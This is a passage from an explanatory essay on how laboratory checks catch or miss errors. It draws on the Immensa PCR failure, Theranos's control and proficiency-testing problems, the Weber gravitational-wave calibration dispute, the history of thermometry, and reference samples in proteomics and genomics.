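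Most of the checks took place before the laboratory opened for this work. The contract required accreditation, an independent assessment of a laboratory's competence, but Test and Trace did not enforce this and asked only whether Immensa was willing to seek it. Immensa had applied for accreditation for its private work, but by then the application covered a different PCR test from the one that went wrong. Test and Trace staff instead reviewed Immensa's documents against 34 criteria, including internal quality control and external quality assessment, without visiting the laboratory.

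On 26 August, the day the documents were approved, Immensa reported that its test had found every positive sample and produced no false positives in a comparison with two other sets of results. UKHSA's investigators could not tell whether the comparison was not sensitive enough to reveal the wrong threshold or whether staff set that threshold afterward. A test with a strict threshold can pass such a comparison if all the positive samples contain plenty of virus.

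The investigators found no evidence that Test and Trace looked at Immensa's control results or its performance on outside samples after testing began. They also found no record that Immensa reported any unusual trend. Some laboratories in the network exchanged test samples, but it is unclear from the records whether Immensa took part.

Outside samples could easily have revealed the fault. If the laboratory missed four in five typical positives, it had less than a 1 percent chance of getting three out of three right. But a scheme with three rounds a year, like the American one, leaves about four months between rounds, and this episode lasted six weeks. A daily control containing only a little virus would have been more suitable, because a strongly positive one might have passed every day.

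Test and Trace did circulate one useful figure every day, each laboratory's share of positive results. Immensa's was below 1 percent on most days, when UKHSA's projection implies it should have been about 12 percent. The staff who received the figures paid more attention to delays and unusable swabs. They explained that the share of positives depends on who is being tested, which is true, but it is hard to see how that could account for such a large gap. The share also jumped from 0.4 percent on 22 September to 18.9 percent on 26 September, then fell back to 0.4 percent on 28 September. Nobody followed this up at the time, and the cause was outside the investigation's remit.

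The error was discovered because many people had also taken a rapid test at home or school. On 8 September, six days after the laboratory started, health officials recorded that 62 people at a school in Bristol had tested positive on rapid tests and 60 of them had then tested negative by PCR. If a rapid test gives a false positive once in 1,000 uses, 60 false positives would take about 60,000 tests. So either the school's rapid tests were badly faulty or something was wrong with the PCR.

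For about a month the national team concentrated on the rapid tests. An internal review later attributed this to the "steadfast assumption" that the problem could not be the laboratories or PCR. On 24 September Test and Trace told health officials to act on the PCR result when it conflicted with the rapid test, because PCR was the "gold standard." PCR is generally more accurate, but that was no evidence that this laboratory was running it properly.

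On 22 September, local staff at a testing site in Weston-super-Mare reported that the site's share of positives seemed to have fallen since its swabs began going to Immensa. The investigators found no evidence that anyone looked into it. By 30 September, the national team also knew of two people who had tested negative by PCR at Immensa but positive at another laboratory. On 7 October, epidemiologists showed that the conflicting results were concentrated in particular regions, especially the South West. Officials then traced the swabs' barcodes to the Wolverhampton laboratory and suspended testing there on 12 October.

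When a rapid test and a PCR test disagree, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. Conflicts should be concentrated in particular batches of rapid tests if those are at fault, and in particular laboratories if the PCR is. Sorting the conflicts by laboratory would probably have settled the question in September, but staff delayed matching individuals' results because they considered the data private. UKHSA now monitors the share of positive results for unexplained discrepancies and checks laboratories' performance reports every day (UKHSA, 2022).

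### Theranos's failed controls

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It began selling tests to the public in 2013, mostly through Walgreens pharmacies. Its own machine, the Edison, only ever ran 12 kinds of test, and the company ran the rest on commercial machines, some of them modified. These details come from *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeal court's opinion upholding the fraud convictions of Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients, so her conviction doesn't establish how accurate the tests were, and the laboratory's own records are better evidence of that.

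Theranos kept using its Edison machines even though they often failed their control checks. According to the Wall Street Journal's reading of a federal inspection report, recounted in *Theranos on the Ropes as Scathing Regulatory Report Is Made Public* (Parloff, 2016), 29 percent of control results on the company's devices fell outside the company's own limits in October 2014. With limits of two standard deviations, a sound method would produce about 4.5 percent. In February 2015, a hormone test on the Edison failed 87 percent of its control checks, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*.

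Holmes blamed the laboratory's poor quality control, not the device. This had some support, because the staff also mishandled controls on ordinary commercial machines. In *Another thing about Theranos*, Sten Westgard quotes the inspectors on a control material with three levels. Under Theranos's policy, staff were supposed to watch for ten results in a row on the same side of the mean, but from January to April 2015, all 376 results were below the mean.

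The control for a blood-clotting test was more than two standard deviations low on 32 of 69 days, and on 23 of those days nobody reran it. On other days staff reran it many times, getting an acceptable result on the sixth try on 7 April and none in 12 tries on 8 September. Repeating a control until it passes largely defeats its purpose, because a fault that makes it fail 80 percent of the time still leaves a 74 percent chance of at least one pass in six tries.

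But bad staff can't explain why the Edison performed badly in the company's own validation studies. Stephen Master, a clinical chemist retained by the prosecution, analyzed these studies and later control records in *Supplement to Expert Report of Stephen Master* (2021). He calculated a sigma score for each test:

sigma = (allowed error − bias) / imprecision

The allowed error, bias and imprecision are all percentages, and Master used Theranos's own figures. If a test has an allowed error of 30 percent, a bias of 6 percent and an imprecision of 12 percent, its sigma is 2, so the average result is two standard deviations inside the limit. By the convention Master used, a sigma above 4 is good and one below 2 is unacceptable. The table gives some of his sigmas, and its last column gives the share of results that would miss by more than the allowed error in the direction of the bias, if results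 follow a bell curve.

| Edison test | Sigma | Results beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy hormone, low levels | 1.00 | 16% |
| The same, with an updated cartridge | 0.54 | 29% |
| Prostate-specific antigen | 1.01 | 16% |
| Thyroid-stimulating hormone | 1.11 | 13% |
| Vitamin D | 1.47 | 7% |
| Prolactin | 2.49 | 0.6% |
| Free thyroxine, higher levels | 3.83 | Under 0.01% |

Master concluded that all the Edison tests were unsuitable for clinical use. The control records showed that even the free thyroxine test, which had scored well, had much more scatter in daily use than in the validation study. Master was working for one side in a criminal case, but Theranos's last laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, had calculated a similar range of scores for the 12 tests. According to Law & Crime, Das told Holmes that the instruments seemed not to have worked "from the very beginning."

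Theranos had also set itself an easy standard. It accepted a test if bias plus imprecision stayed within the allowed error, which meant accepting a sigma as low as 1. The usual rule doubles the imprecision before adding it to the bias. Master estimated that if 15 tests only just met Theranos's standard, two or three would fail each round of proficiency testing.

### When no outside test is said to fit

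Theranos took part in proficiency testing, but not with the Edison. Carreyrou (2015), in *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, the Wall Street Journal's original investigation, reports that in early 2014 employees split some of the proficiency samples and ran one part on the Edison and the other on commercial machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer test. When an employee asked which results to report, Balwani replied that the samples should never have been run on the Edison. Former employees said he then ordered staff to use only the commercial machines for proficiency samples, although they routinely used the Edison to run the same four tests on patients' samples.

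The former employees feared that this broke the federal rule on treating test samples like patients' specimens. An employee described the practice anonymously to New York's public-health laboratory, and an official there replied that it sounded like "a form of PT cheating." Theranos said that the split samples were leftovers used for extra experiments, and that it had told regulators about its methods. It later pointed out that the federal inspection had produced no finding of cheating. Without such a finding, the allegation rests mainly on former employees' accounts and internal emails, though this doesn't clear the company.

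Theranos's defense was that no outside test suited its technology. It said that no other laboratory had its Edison device, so there was no peer group for comparison, and that preservatives in the test samples could distort the device's results. It therefore used what it called "alternative assessment," comparing the Edison with other machines in its own laboratory.

Part of this was reasonable, since processed samples can make a sound method look wrong. In The Verge's *Theranos doesn’t want its tech compared to other machines* (2015), the pathologist James Nichols agreed that some samples can only be compared on the same instrument, but said others work across manufacturers. Theranos had itself used an outside comparison to get its herpes test approved, testing 100 serum samples that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had already characterized and sending the results back for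 confirmation.

If preservatives caused the disagreement, the Edison and a commercial machine should agree on fresh blood from the same patients. A laboratory can make this comparison in-house, and it may be the best test available for a new method. But Theranos chose the samples, set the limits and decided what a disagreement meant, and no outsider could give it a failing result. An outside laboratory could have measured half of each specimen and held its results until Theranos had submitted its own.

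Preservatives are also a poor excuse for the Edison's failed internal controls, which don't require a peer group. A preservative may shift a machine's readings of a control, but it also shifts the laboratory's past average, so a precise machine should still stay within its limits.

### Blood from a finger

Theranos had another problem that proficiency samples could not reveal, because those samples arrive in vials rather than being drawn by finger prick. Blood from a finger prick often mixes with fluid from the surrounding tissue, which can change the result even when the machine works properly. Most of the company's common chemistry tests ran on commercial machines, so the lab could have scored perfectly on a proficiency sample using the same machine that was giving patients wrong results.

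Master found the evidence in Theranos's own comparisons of finger and vein blood. Among samples with normal potassium by an approved test on vein blood, 6.2 percent had a finger result above 6 millimoles per liter, high enough for the doctor to need an urgent call. For bicarbonate, finger results had almost no relationship to vein results, with an R² of 0.07, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. For sodium, R² was 0.41. Sodium varies so little between people that even good methods can have a fairly low R², but it was 0.84 when Master's own laboratory compared two established commercial methods.

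Some doctors noticed errors when another laboratory repeated the test. Gary Betz, an internist in Phoenix, had a patient whose potassium was close to the critical level according to Theranos. Another laboratory found it normal three days later. Theranos objected to drawing conclusions from a handful of anecdotes, and a single case like this is weak evidence, since potassium can change in three days.

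Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, compared Theranos more systematically with the two largest American laboratory companies. Parloff (2016), in *Theranos Is Dealt Another Blow, With ‘Abnormal’ Results In New Lab Study*, wrote that Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the others, although its results mostly agreed with theirs. A customer who checked a few ordinary results elsewhere might therefore have found nothing wrong.

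Employees noticed the problems first. New York forwarded the anonymous complaint to federal regulators in the spring of 2014, but the inspection that exposed the control failures came in late 2015. Theranos then voided two years of Edison results, Huddleston (2016) reported in *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results*. In July 2016 regulators banned the company, Holmes, the former chief operating officer and the former medical director from owning or operating a laboratory for two years, according to The Dark Report's *Theranos Now Scrambling To Save What It Can* (2016).

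### Errors in one batch or one patient

Honest laboratories with good machines can also miss errors. One cause is a new batch of reagent that reacts differently with patients' blood than with control material. The daily controls and a comparison on ten patients' specimens both missed the faulty thyroid-antibody reagent in Beijing.

Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain why the reagent passed the comparison. To raise the share of positives from 11 to 52.5 percent, it must have turned about 47 percent of negative results positive. If nine of the ten specimens were truly negative, the chance that all nine would stay negative at that rate is about 1 in 300. Since the vials differed so much, staff may have used a good one for the comparison, or the reagent may have deteriorated afterward.

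Comparing batches on ten specimens also often misses small shifts. If each measurement has an imprecision of 5 percent, the average difference between two batches is uncertain by about plus or minus 4 percent. A new batch that reads 3 percent higher than the last will usually pass. If the next three batches each add another 3 percent, results will end up almost 13 percent too high, even though each batch may have passed. Keeping some frozen patients' specimens and measuring them with every new batch can reveal this drift, provided the analyte survives freezing.

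The opposite can happen too. Suppose a new batch reads the control 10 percent too low because of a preservative but reads patients' blood correctly. If the staff recalibrate the machine to correct the control's reading, patients' results will be about 10 percent too high.

Other errors come from a substance in one patient's blood. Many hormone tests capture the hormone with antibodies, which are held to a surface by the strong bond between biotin, a vitamin, and the protein streptavidin. If a patient takes large doses of biotin, often sold for hair and nails, the free biotin occupies the streptavidin, so less of the captured material stays on the surface. This weakens the signal, which indicates less hormone in some tests and more in others. A healthy person can therefore get a falsely low result for thyroid-stimulating hormone and a falsely high one for thyroxine, which together look like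 an overactive thyroid.

A patient's own antibodies can cause similar trouble by linking the test's antibodies together when no hormone is present. This can make a blood test for pregnancy positive in a woman who isn't pregnant. A urine test will usually be negative, because the interfering antibodies are too large to pass into urine in any quantity.

Proficiency samples are very unlikely to reveal either problem. They usually come from a large pool of donors, so if one donor in 100 has an interfering antibody, the pool contains it at a hundredth of the strength. Repeating the test on the same machine doesn't help, since the interfering substance is still in the tube. Usually a doctor notices that the result doesn't fit the patient, and the laboratory then tries a different method or dilutes the specimen. If diluting it by half doesn't halve the measured concentration, something is probably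 interfering.

### Copied answers

A laboratory can also get a good score by reporting another laboratory's answers, although it can lose its certificate for sending its samples away. The organizer can sometimes detect copying from the answers alone. Suppose two laboratories measure glucose independently, with a standard deviation of 3 milligrams per deciliter, and report whole numbers. They will agree exactly on about one sample in 11, and on all five samples about seven times in a million. A match on all five is a reason to ask questions but isn't proof, because 1,000 laboratories form almost 500,000 pairs, and three or four pairs would match by chance. Comparing answers also wouldn't catch a laboratory that runs the test samples on a different machine from the one it uses for patients. Catching that takes an employee who speaks up, an inspector who compares the records for test samples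 and patients, or a disguised sample.

### How the errors came to light

The table sorts these failures by why the checks did not stop them.

| Failure | Why the checks did not stop it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Immensa's threshold | Fault outside the step anyone was testing, then ignored warnings | Rapid tests and a second laboratory |
| Theranos's finger-prick potassium | Fault outside the tested step | Vein blood from the same people |
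| Theranos's control failures | Ignored warnings | Employees and inspectors |
| Edison kept away from proficiency samples | Evasion | Employees and a reporter |
| Beijing's reagent batch | Unrepresentative test samples | A change in patients' results |
| Biotin or a patient's antibodies | Unrepresentative test samples | Another method, or a patient whose symptoms don't fit |

Independent measurements exposed the problems with Immensa's threshold and Theranos's potassium results, and they are also the usual way to confirm interference in one patient's blood. The Beijing hospital's check was less clearly independent because it compared its results with its own past results, but thousands of patients' specimens gave it information that the controls did not. Evidence of the control failures and evasion at Theranos was already in the company's files, so exposing them required no new measurements.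 More test samples would have helped little there unless someone outside the company could see the results and stop the testing.

This list is probably missing the errors that are hardest to find. People caught Immensa's mistake in six weeks because millions of rapid tests happened to be in use. If PCR had been the only test for the virus, a school with 60 false negatives would have appeared to have very little COVID-19.

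## Why can success on known samples justify trust in an unknown one?

When rapid tests exposed Immensa's error, nobody knew for certain who was infected, so officials had to compare one imperfect test with another. Clinical laboratories are always in this position, because nobody knows a patient's true glucose level before or after measuring it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Eran Tal notes a common view that we can't know the exact true values of most quantities in science.

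Doctors can still trust the result, because it came from a process that has done well on similar samples whose values someone had already established. Written out, the argument is:

1. The laboratory's process has measured this quantity many times in test samples with known values, and nearly all the results were close enough.
2. Those values came from a source that does not share the process's errors.
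3. The process responds to the test samples as it responds to patients' specimens, throughout the range of values that patients have.
4. This patient's specimen got the same treatment as the test samples, and the process has not changed since the last test.
5. If the process had been failing its tests, someone would have stopped it from producing this result.

Therefore, this patient's result is probably close enough to the true value.

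The premise about stopping a failing process matters, even though consequences don't make a measurement more accurate, because doctors rarely see a laboratory's test scores. They see only that the laboratory is still reporting results, which is evidence of good scores only if bad scores would have led someone to step in.

Saying that a patient's result is probably right describes the laboratory's process more than the patient. If 98 percent of results on suitable test samples are close enough, then 98 percent is a fair estimate of the chance that a patient's result is too, provided the laboratory knows nothing unusual about the patient. The estimate is no longer fair once the doctor learns that the patient takes large doses of biotin, because the test samples probably contained very little of it.

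### What the argument needs

The table breaks the premises into seven conditions. Most of the failures are ones that laboratories have already had.

| Premise | Condition | How it has failed or could fail | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The process measures the same quantity many times | Five samples a round usually pass a laboratory that gets one result in five wrong | Keep a long record of results on known samples |
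| 2 | The process and the outside value have independent errors | Six makers of analyzers trace cholesterol to one older method, so they could share its bias | Set the value by a different kind of method |
| 3 | Test samples behave like patients' specimens | One testosterone test read 3.6 percent low on processed samples but 28.4 percent low on native serum | Measure both kinds of sample by two methods |
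| 3 | Test samples cover the range met in practice | Testosterone tests that were adequate for men were close to useless for women | Include very low and very high samples |
| 4 | Staff treat test samples like patients' specimens | Laboratories got four times as many lead samples wrong when the samples were in disguise | Disguise some of the samples |
| 4 | The process stays stable between tests | A faulty batch of reagent in Beijing produced false positives for weeks | Run controls every day and track patients' results |
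| 5 | Failure has consequences | Theranos kept using machines that failed their controls | Let an outsider see the scores and stop the work |

The condition that laboratories measure the same quantity many times can be hard to meet, because it isn't always clear what counts as the same quantity. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues point out in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* that some substances occur in several molecular forms, which different methods detect in different proportions. Two laboratories can then report different values for one specimen even if neither made a mistake. Experts may have to decide which mixture of forms matters to doctors before there can be a right answer to compare those values with.

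A test's average bias can hide errors that vary with concentration. Tosoh's testosterone test has tended to read too low at low concentrations and too high at higher ones. In the German hormone surveys, Vierbaum and colleagues found that its bias on native sera was 29.9 percentage points lower than on processed samples. When they compared only samples with mid-range concentrations, the gap fell to 14.6 points, so much of the original gap seems to have come from differences in concentration rather than processing.

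### Substitutes for a gravitational wave

The requirement that test samples behave like real ones has caused a long argument outside medicine. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detector was a heavy metal bar that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passed. Six other experiments found nothing.

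Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors weren't good enough. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists during the dispute, argued that the experiments alone could not settle which was true. A good detector is one that gives correct results, but nobody knew whether the correct result was waves or no waves. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

Calibration can help settle a dispute over a detector if both sides accept that the test signal resembles the real one. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their own bars and detected them, while Weber's way of analyzing the data failed to pick up such pulses. But the pulses were electrical, and someone could dispute whether an electrical push on a bar resembles a gravitational wave. Collins, summarizing this argument from his book *Changing Order* (1985), writes that Weber could have defended his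 claim for longer if he had rejected the electrical calibration. Weber could even have rejected tests that used gravity itself, such as spinning dumbbells near the bar, because the pull of a nearby mass is not a wave.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the scientific community had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. He lists them in *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Slobodan Perović. Weber had suggested that real waves produced longer pulses than expected, which his own analysis was better at finding. The critics therefore ran his analysis on their data and searched specifically for long pulses, but still found nothing. They exchanged data and computer programs to check each other's work. Weber admitted that a programming error had produced false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches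 between two data sets that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

Franklin also thinks Collins chose an unusual case. He writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the substitute signal is clearly adequate in most physics experiments, and that when its adequacy isn't clear, physicists work hard to demonstrate it. Sometimes they hardly need a substitute signal. Collins himself had studied a scientist who struggled to build a type of laser, and everyone agreed that such a laser was working if it could vaporize concrete.

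Franklin seems right that physicists had good grounds to disbelieve Weber. The programming error and the four-hour gap count against him whether or not an electrical pulse resembles a wave. But these are reasons to distrust Weber's analysis, and they don't show that the critics' detectors would have responded to a real wave. Collins has a point that calibration could show this only if the pulses were a good enough substitute for a wave. He thinks Franklin takes him to claim that the critics were irrational or that repeating an experiment is impossible, but he claims neither. In a chapter they wrote together in 2016, Franklin and Collins still disagree about how to interpret the episode, but they describe this as an ordinary disagreement between historians and no longer one of deep principle.

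### Measuring the resemblance

A control material is also a substitute, in this case for a patient's blood. But a clinical laboratory can measure commutability, so it doesn't have to argue about whether the substitute is adequate.

Miller and colleagues describe how to test whether a material behaves like patients' specimens. Researchers measure the material and real patients' specimens by two methods, then check whether the difference between the methods is about the same on the material as on the specimens. Suppose the second method reads 18 percent higher than the first on patients' specimens, and the researchers will accept a difference of 5 percentage points from that. A material on which the second method reads 20 percent higher passes, and one on which it reads 30 percent higher fails.

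The researchers check whether the test samples resemble patients' blood by comparing relationships between the two methods' results. Neither method has to be accurate, and nobody needs to know the true value of any specimen, so the check doesn't depend on the answers that the test samples are supposed to help provide.

The comparison can miss an error that affects both methods equally. If a preservative raises both methods' readings by 15 percent, the gap between them doesn't change and the material passes. Including a reference method that the preservative doesn't affect would reveal the error.

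If each sample has a reference value, comparing results on processed samples and native sera can also help show whether the method or the material is at fault. Results from bioMérieux's testosterone test were about equally low on both, so Vierbaum and colleagues attributed the error to the test. For Siemens's IMMULITE test, they concluded that the processed samples had hidden the error. The cause was less clear for another Siemens test, for progesterone. Its bias on native sera was about 19 points below its bias on processed samples in one survey and about 19 points above it in another.

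The verdict on a processed sample also depends on how large a difference people will accept, and there is no agreed way to choose that limit. Vierbaum and colleagues set limits of 15 percent for testosterone and 20 percent for the other two hormones, and 9 of the 19 combinations of hormone and test exceeded them in at least one survey. After allowing for the scatter on native sera, they judged the processed samples very likely unsuitable for only two combinations. A noisy method can also make the verdict inconclusive. In an example from Miller and colleagues, three of five materials passed and two failed, but replacing one of the two methods being compared with a noisier one made the result uncertain for three of the five.

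A test material that behaves like patients' blood on one instrument may not do so on another. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* compared samples on five bedside glucose meters. Three commercial control materials behaved like patients' blood on three, two and four of the meters, respectively, while whole blood that the researchers prepared did so on all five.

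Even a good study has limited scope. Miller and colleagues say that its conclusions strictly apply only to the methods and reagent batches it tested, and that extending them to later batches is an assumption, though a reasonable one. They also advise leaving out specimens known to contain interfering substances, so a material can pass without resembling the blood of a patient who takes biotin.

Measuring how closely a known sample matches real specimens requires a second method and specimens that everyone accepts as real. Weber and his critics could not make this measurement because they had no agreed gravitational wave to compare with their electrical pulses.

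The observatories LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA, which use laser light instead of metal bars, have now detected more than 300 gravitational waves. They normally calibrate their detectors with auxiliary lasers and sensors. LIGO's *Astrophysical calibration using two exceptional black hole mergers* describes two very strong waves that arrived when the detector at Hanford, in Washington State, was poorly calibrated. For one of them, researchers inferred the calibration error from the wave itself by comparing the recording with what Einstein's theory predicts. This let them check their usual method against a real wave, and the error it gave fell within the range they had inferred.

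When the other wave arrived, several of Hanford's sensors weren't recording, so physicists could calibrate the data only by using as their standard the wave itself, a phenomenon they had once disputed. This calibration assumes that Einstein's theory describes the wave correctly, so Hanford's recording of that wave is weaker evidence for the theory than an independently calibrated one would be.

### Where the first known values came from

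The argument also depends on samples with known values, and someone had to establish the first ones with nothing to check them against. The philosopher Hasok Chang studied how this happened with temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on his book of the same name, explains the difficulty. A thermometer shows how much a liquid has expanded. To convert this into a temperature, its maker must know how the liquid expands as it warms, but learning that seems to require a working thermometer.

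Early thermometers could agree at the two points used to calibrate them and still disagree in between. Makers could mark each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but when a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

In work published in 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and ice-cold water in known amounts. Equal amounts should give a temperature halfway between the two. On his scale, which put boiling water at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 with mercury and 33.7 with alcohol, so he favored mercury. But he assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. Other scientists, including John Dalton, disputed this, and testing it directly would have required a thermometer that everyone trusted.

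In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tried a more modest test, checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. This required no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because their glass also expanded, by an amount that depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another, made of a different glass, read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C.

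Checking for this kind of agreement can rule an instrument out but can't prove it right. If two types of thermometer had each passed Regnault's test while disagreeing with one another, he could not have used it to choose between them. He also used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to correct for a little air in its thin tubes. This was acceptable because an error in that correction would hardly have affected the result.

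Chang calls this way of making progress epistemic iteration. People begin with a crude standard, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. According to Tal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earliest idea of temperature was a rough ordering of things from hot to cold, which thermometers later made more precise.

In clinical chemistry, Philadelphia pathologists exchanged serum that nobody had evaluated to check, as Regnault had with his instruments, whether their results agreed. They did not. Today's reference methods are much more accurate, but they also rest on earlier rounds of comparison and correction. A value counts as "known" when many attempts to find an error in the methods behind it have failed, and later work can still correct it.

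### Three research claims

Suppose a chemist makes a new compound and reports that it melts at 141°C. Nobody has melted this compound before, but chemists have long measured melting points, and the chemist can check the thermometer with pure standards known to melt just above and below 141°C. The premise most likely to fail is that the standards behave like the new compound. The standards are pure and stable, but the new compound may contain leftover solvent, which usually lowers the melting point, or may break down as it warms. The chemist can check for both by purifying the compound again and by melting the same sample twice. If the melting point doesn't change, the argument for trusting it is nearly as strong as it is for a patient's glucose result.

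Suppose researchers report that a drug blocks a newly discovered enzyme. They mix the drug and enzyme with a substance that glows when the enzyme cuts it, so a dim glow suggests the drug is working. They have tested the procedure with known drugs, but only on a familiar enzyme. The premise that known samples behave like the unknown one is again the first to fail, and this time nobody can measure by how much. The drug might dim the glow by absorbing light, or the enzyme might behave differently in a test tube than in a cell. A commutability study would need several substances that everyone agrees block this enzyme, and none exist yet.

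That is close to Weber's situation, though these researchers have more options. They can use a second method that doesn't depend on light to check whether the drug attaches to the enzyme. Substances that pass both tests could become the first standards for later work, as air thermometers did. It is much harder to tell whether the drug helps patients, because the enzyme in the tube is itself a substitute for a sick person.

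For a claim about a new causal mechanism, the argument fails at its first premise, before anyone can ask whether the test samples resemble the real ones. Suppose researchers report that a gene causes a disease by making nerve cells produce too much of a certain protein. They can calibrate their measurements of the gene's activity, the protein and the dying cells. But the premise requires a record of repeated success at measuring the same quantity. They have no such record, because a mechanism isn't a quantity and researchers establish each one with a different combination of experiments.

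Accurate measurements still help, but they aren't enough to establish the conclusion. If the claim depends on five measurements, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 77 percent. Even if they are all right, a laboratory that gets full marks for measuring the protein could still wrongly conclude that the protein causes the disease, when the disease is raising the protein.

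## What happened when research laboratories were sent samples with known answers?

Scientists in several fields have tested laboratories by mailing them proteins, DNA or old wood that someone had already characterized. A new causal mechanism can't be tested this way, because nobody knows the answer in advance. The results show which steps of the work were reliable. In a large test of protein analysis, the instruments did well and many of the errors came after the measurements.

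### Twenty proteins

Laboratories that study many proteins at once usually start by cutting them into short pieces, called peptides, with the enzyme trypsin. A mass spectrometer weighs the peptides, breaks them and weighs the fragments. Software then searches a database for proteins that would produce those weights and lists the best matches, which the laboratory reports as its answer.

Critics considered proteomics unreliable, and in 2005 the journal *Nature* challenged the Human Proteome Organisation (HUPO), an international scientific society, to set standards for it. HUPO (2009) announced the results of the three-year study that followed. Tim Wehr, a scientist at the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, described the study in detail for a trade magazine. The organizers grew 20 human proteins in bacteria, purified each to at least 95 percent, and mixed them in equal amounts. They sent the mixture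 to 27 laboratories chosen for their expertise, three of which belonged to instrument vendors. Each laboratory used its normal methods, but the organizers asked them all to search the same database.

Only seven laboratories correctly reported all 20 proteins. The other 20 fell into three groups.

| Laboratories | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| 7 | They gave proteins the wrong names |
| 6 | They gave wrong names, reported proteins that were not in the mixture, and listed some proteins more than once |
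| 7 | They had several problems, such as poor cutting by trypsin, missed peptides, search errors and overly strict criteria for a match |

The organizers then collected everyone's raw data and analyzed it together. According to McGill University's *Proteomics*, a press release from the senior author's university, every laboratory had initially detected all 20 proteins, but some had rejected them in later analysis. At least the first group had therefore gone wrong in interpreting the data rather than in measuring the sample. The database caused much of the trouble because it listed the same protein under several identifiers, and the search software could not determine which one to report.

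The central analysis may make the instruments look a little better than they were. The organizers knew which 20 proteins to expect, and a faint signal is easier to accept when you know the protein is there. A laboratory studying a patient's tissue does not have that advantage.

A second task was much harder. The organizers had chosen proteins that each contained at least one peptide of about 1,250 daltons (a dalton is roughly the weight of a hydrogen atom). Many instruments analyze only some of the peptides that reach them, so the task tested whether laboratories would miss any. Only one laboratory found all 22. Six of the peptides contained cysteine, an amino acid that chemists modify before the analysis, and only three other laboratories reported any of those six. Software that doesn't allow for the modification searches for the wrong weight.

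With the organizers' guidance, all the laboratories eventually identified the 20 proteins, although the peptide task still needed work. This shows that they could correct their mistakes once someone pointed them out, but it is weaker evidence that they would get the next unknown mixture right without help.

The mixture was also far simpler than real samples, which, Wehr notes, can contain hundreds of thousands of substances in very unequal amounts. *P2P proteomics* reports that in 2006, 78 laboratories analyzed a somewhat larger mixture of 48 purified proteins, and only 35 percent of them correctly identified more than 40.

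Clinical schemes normally score only the final answer. Here, that would have shown that 20 laboratories had failed, but not that their instruments had detected the proteins, so the laboratories might have been advised to buy better mass spectrometers.

### A genome to check against

A DNA sequencing machine reads a person's genome in fragments. Software works out where each fragment fits on a standard human genome, then lists the variants, which are the places where the person's DNA differs from the standard. Some stretches of DNA occur in several nearly identical copies, so a short fragment from one of them may seem to fit equally well in several places.

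NIST, which hosts the Genome in a Bottle consortium, distributes DNA from seven people: the donor of a pilot sample and two families of father, mother and son. A laboratory can check its work by sequencing the DNA and comparing its list of variants with the consortium's. The most thoroughly studied sample, HG002, comes from a son of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry.

No single method was good enough to establish the right answers, so the consortium combined several. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads* (Wagner, Olson and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules experts wrote for deciding where in the genome to trust each method. They left out regions where every method might make the same error, and places where methods disagreed with no sign of which was wrong. These exclusions removed many of the hardest cases, which is part of why the answers are reliable.

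Two checks suggest that the remaining answers are good. Nearly all of a child's variants should come from the parents, and only 0.05 percent of the nearly 5 million variants in HG002's family did not fit the rules of inheritance. More than half of these could have been new mutations. The researchers also used Sanger sequencing, an older method, to check variants in 21 medically important genes that are hard to read. The results matched for 1,516 variants and differed for five.

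The regions left out of the reference have shrunk over time. The first version, in 2014, covered about 77 percent of the DNA on the 22 numbered chromosomes, according to *Unraveling the hidden complexity of cancer through long-read sequencing*. Later versions covered 85 and then 92 percent, partly because newer machines read much longer fragments. When the researchers scored the same set of short-read results against both later versions, the 92 percent version revealed eight times as many missed variants as the 85 percent version.

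### The truth challenges

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used these samples in open competitions on its precisionFDA website. The answers for HG002 were still unpublished during the first competition, in 2016. Twenty teams submitted 64 sets of results to the second, in 2020 (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2022, *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2*). Every team started from the same sequencing data, so the second challenge tested the software and not the laboratory work.

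The organizers scored entries by F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of real variants that the software found, and precision is the share of reported variants that were real. The best entry using only short fragments had a recall of 0.961 and a precision of 0.978 in regions that are difficult to map, which gives an F1 of 0.969. Its F1 across all the regions tested was 0.997, so it fell short of a perfect score by about ten times as much in the difficult regions. The best entries that combined several sequencing technologies had an overall F1 of 0.999.

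Scores also depended on what the reference covered. When the organizers rescored the 2016 winners against the newer reference, error rates for single-letter variants rose as much as tenfold. The winners had scored better in 2016 because the test excluded most of the regions where they did badly.

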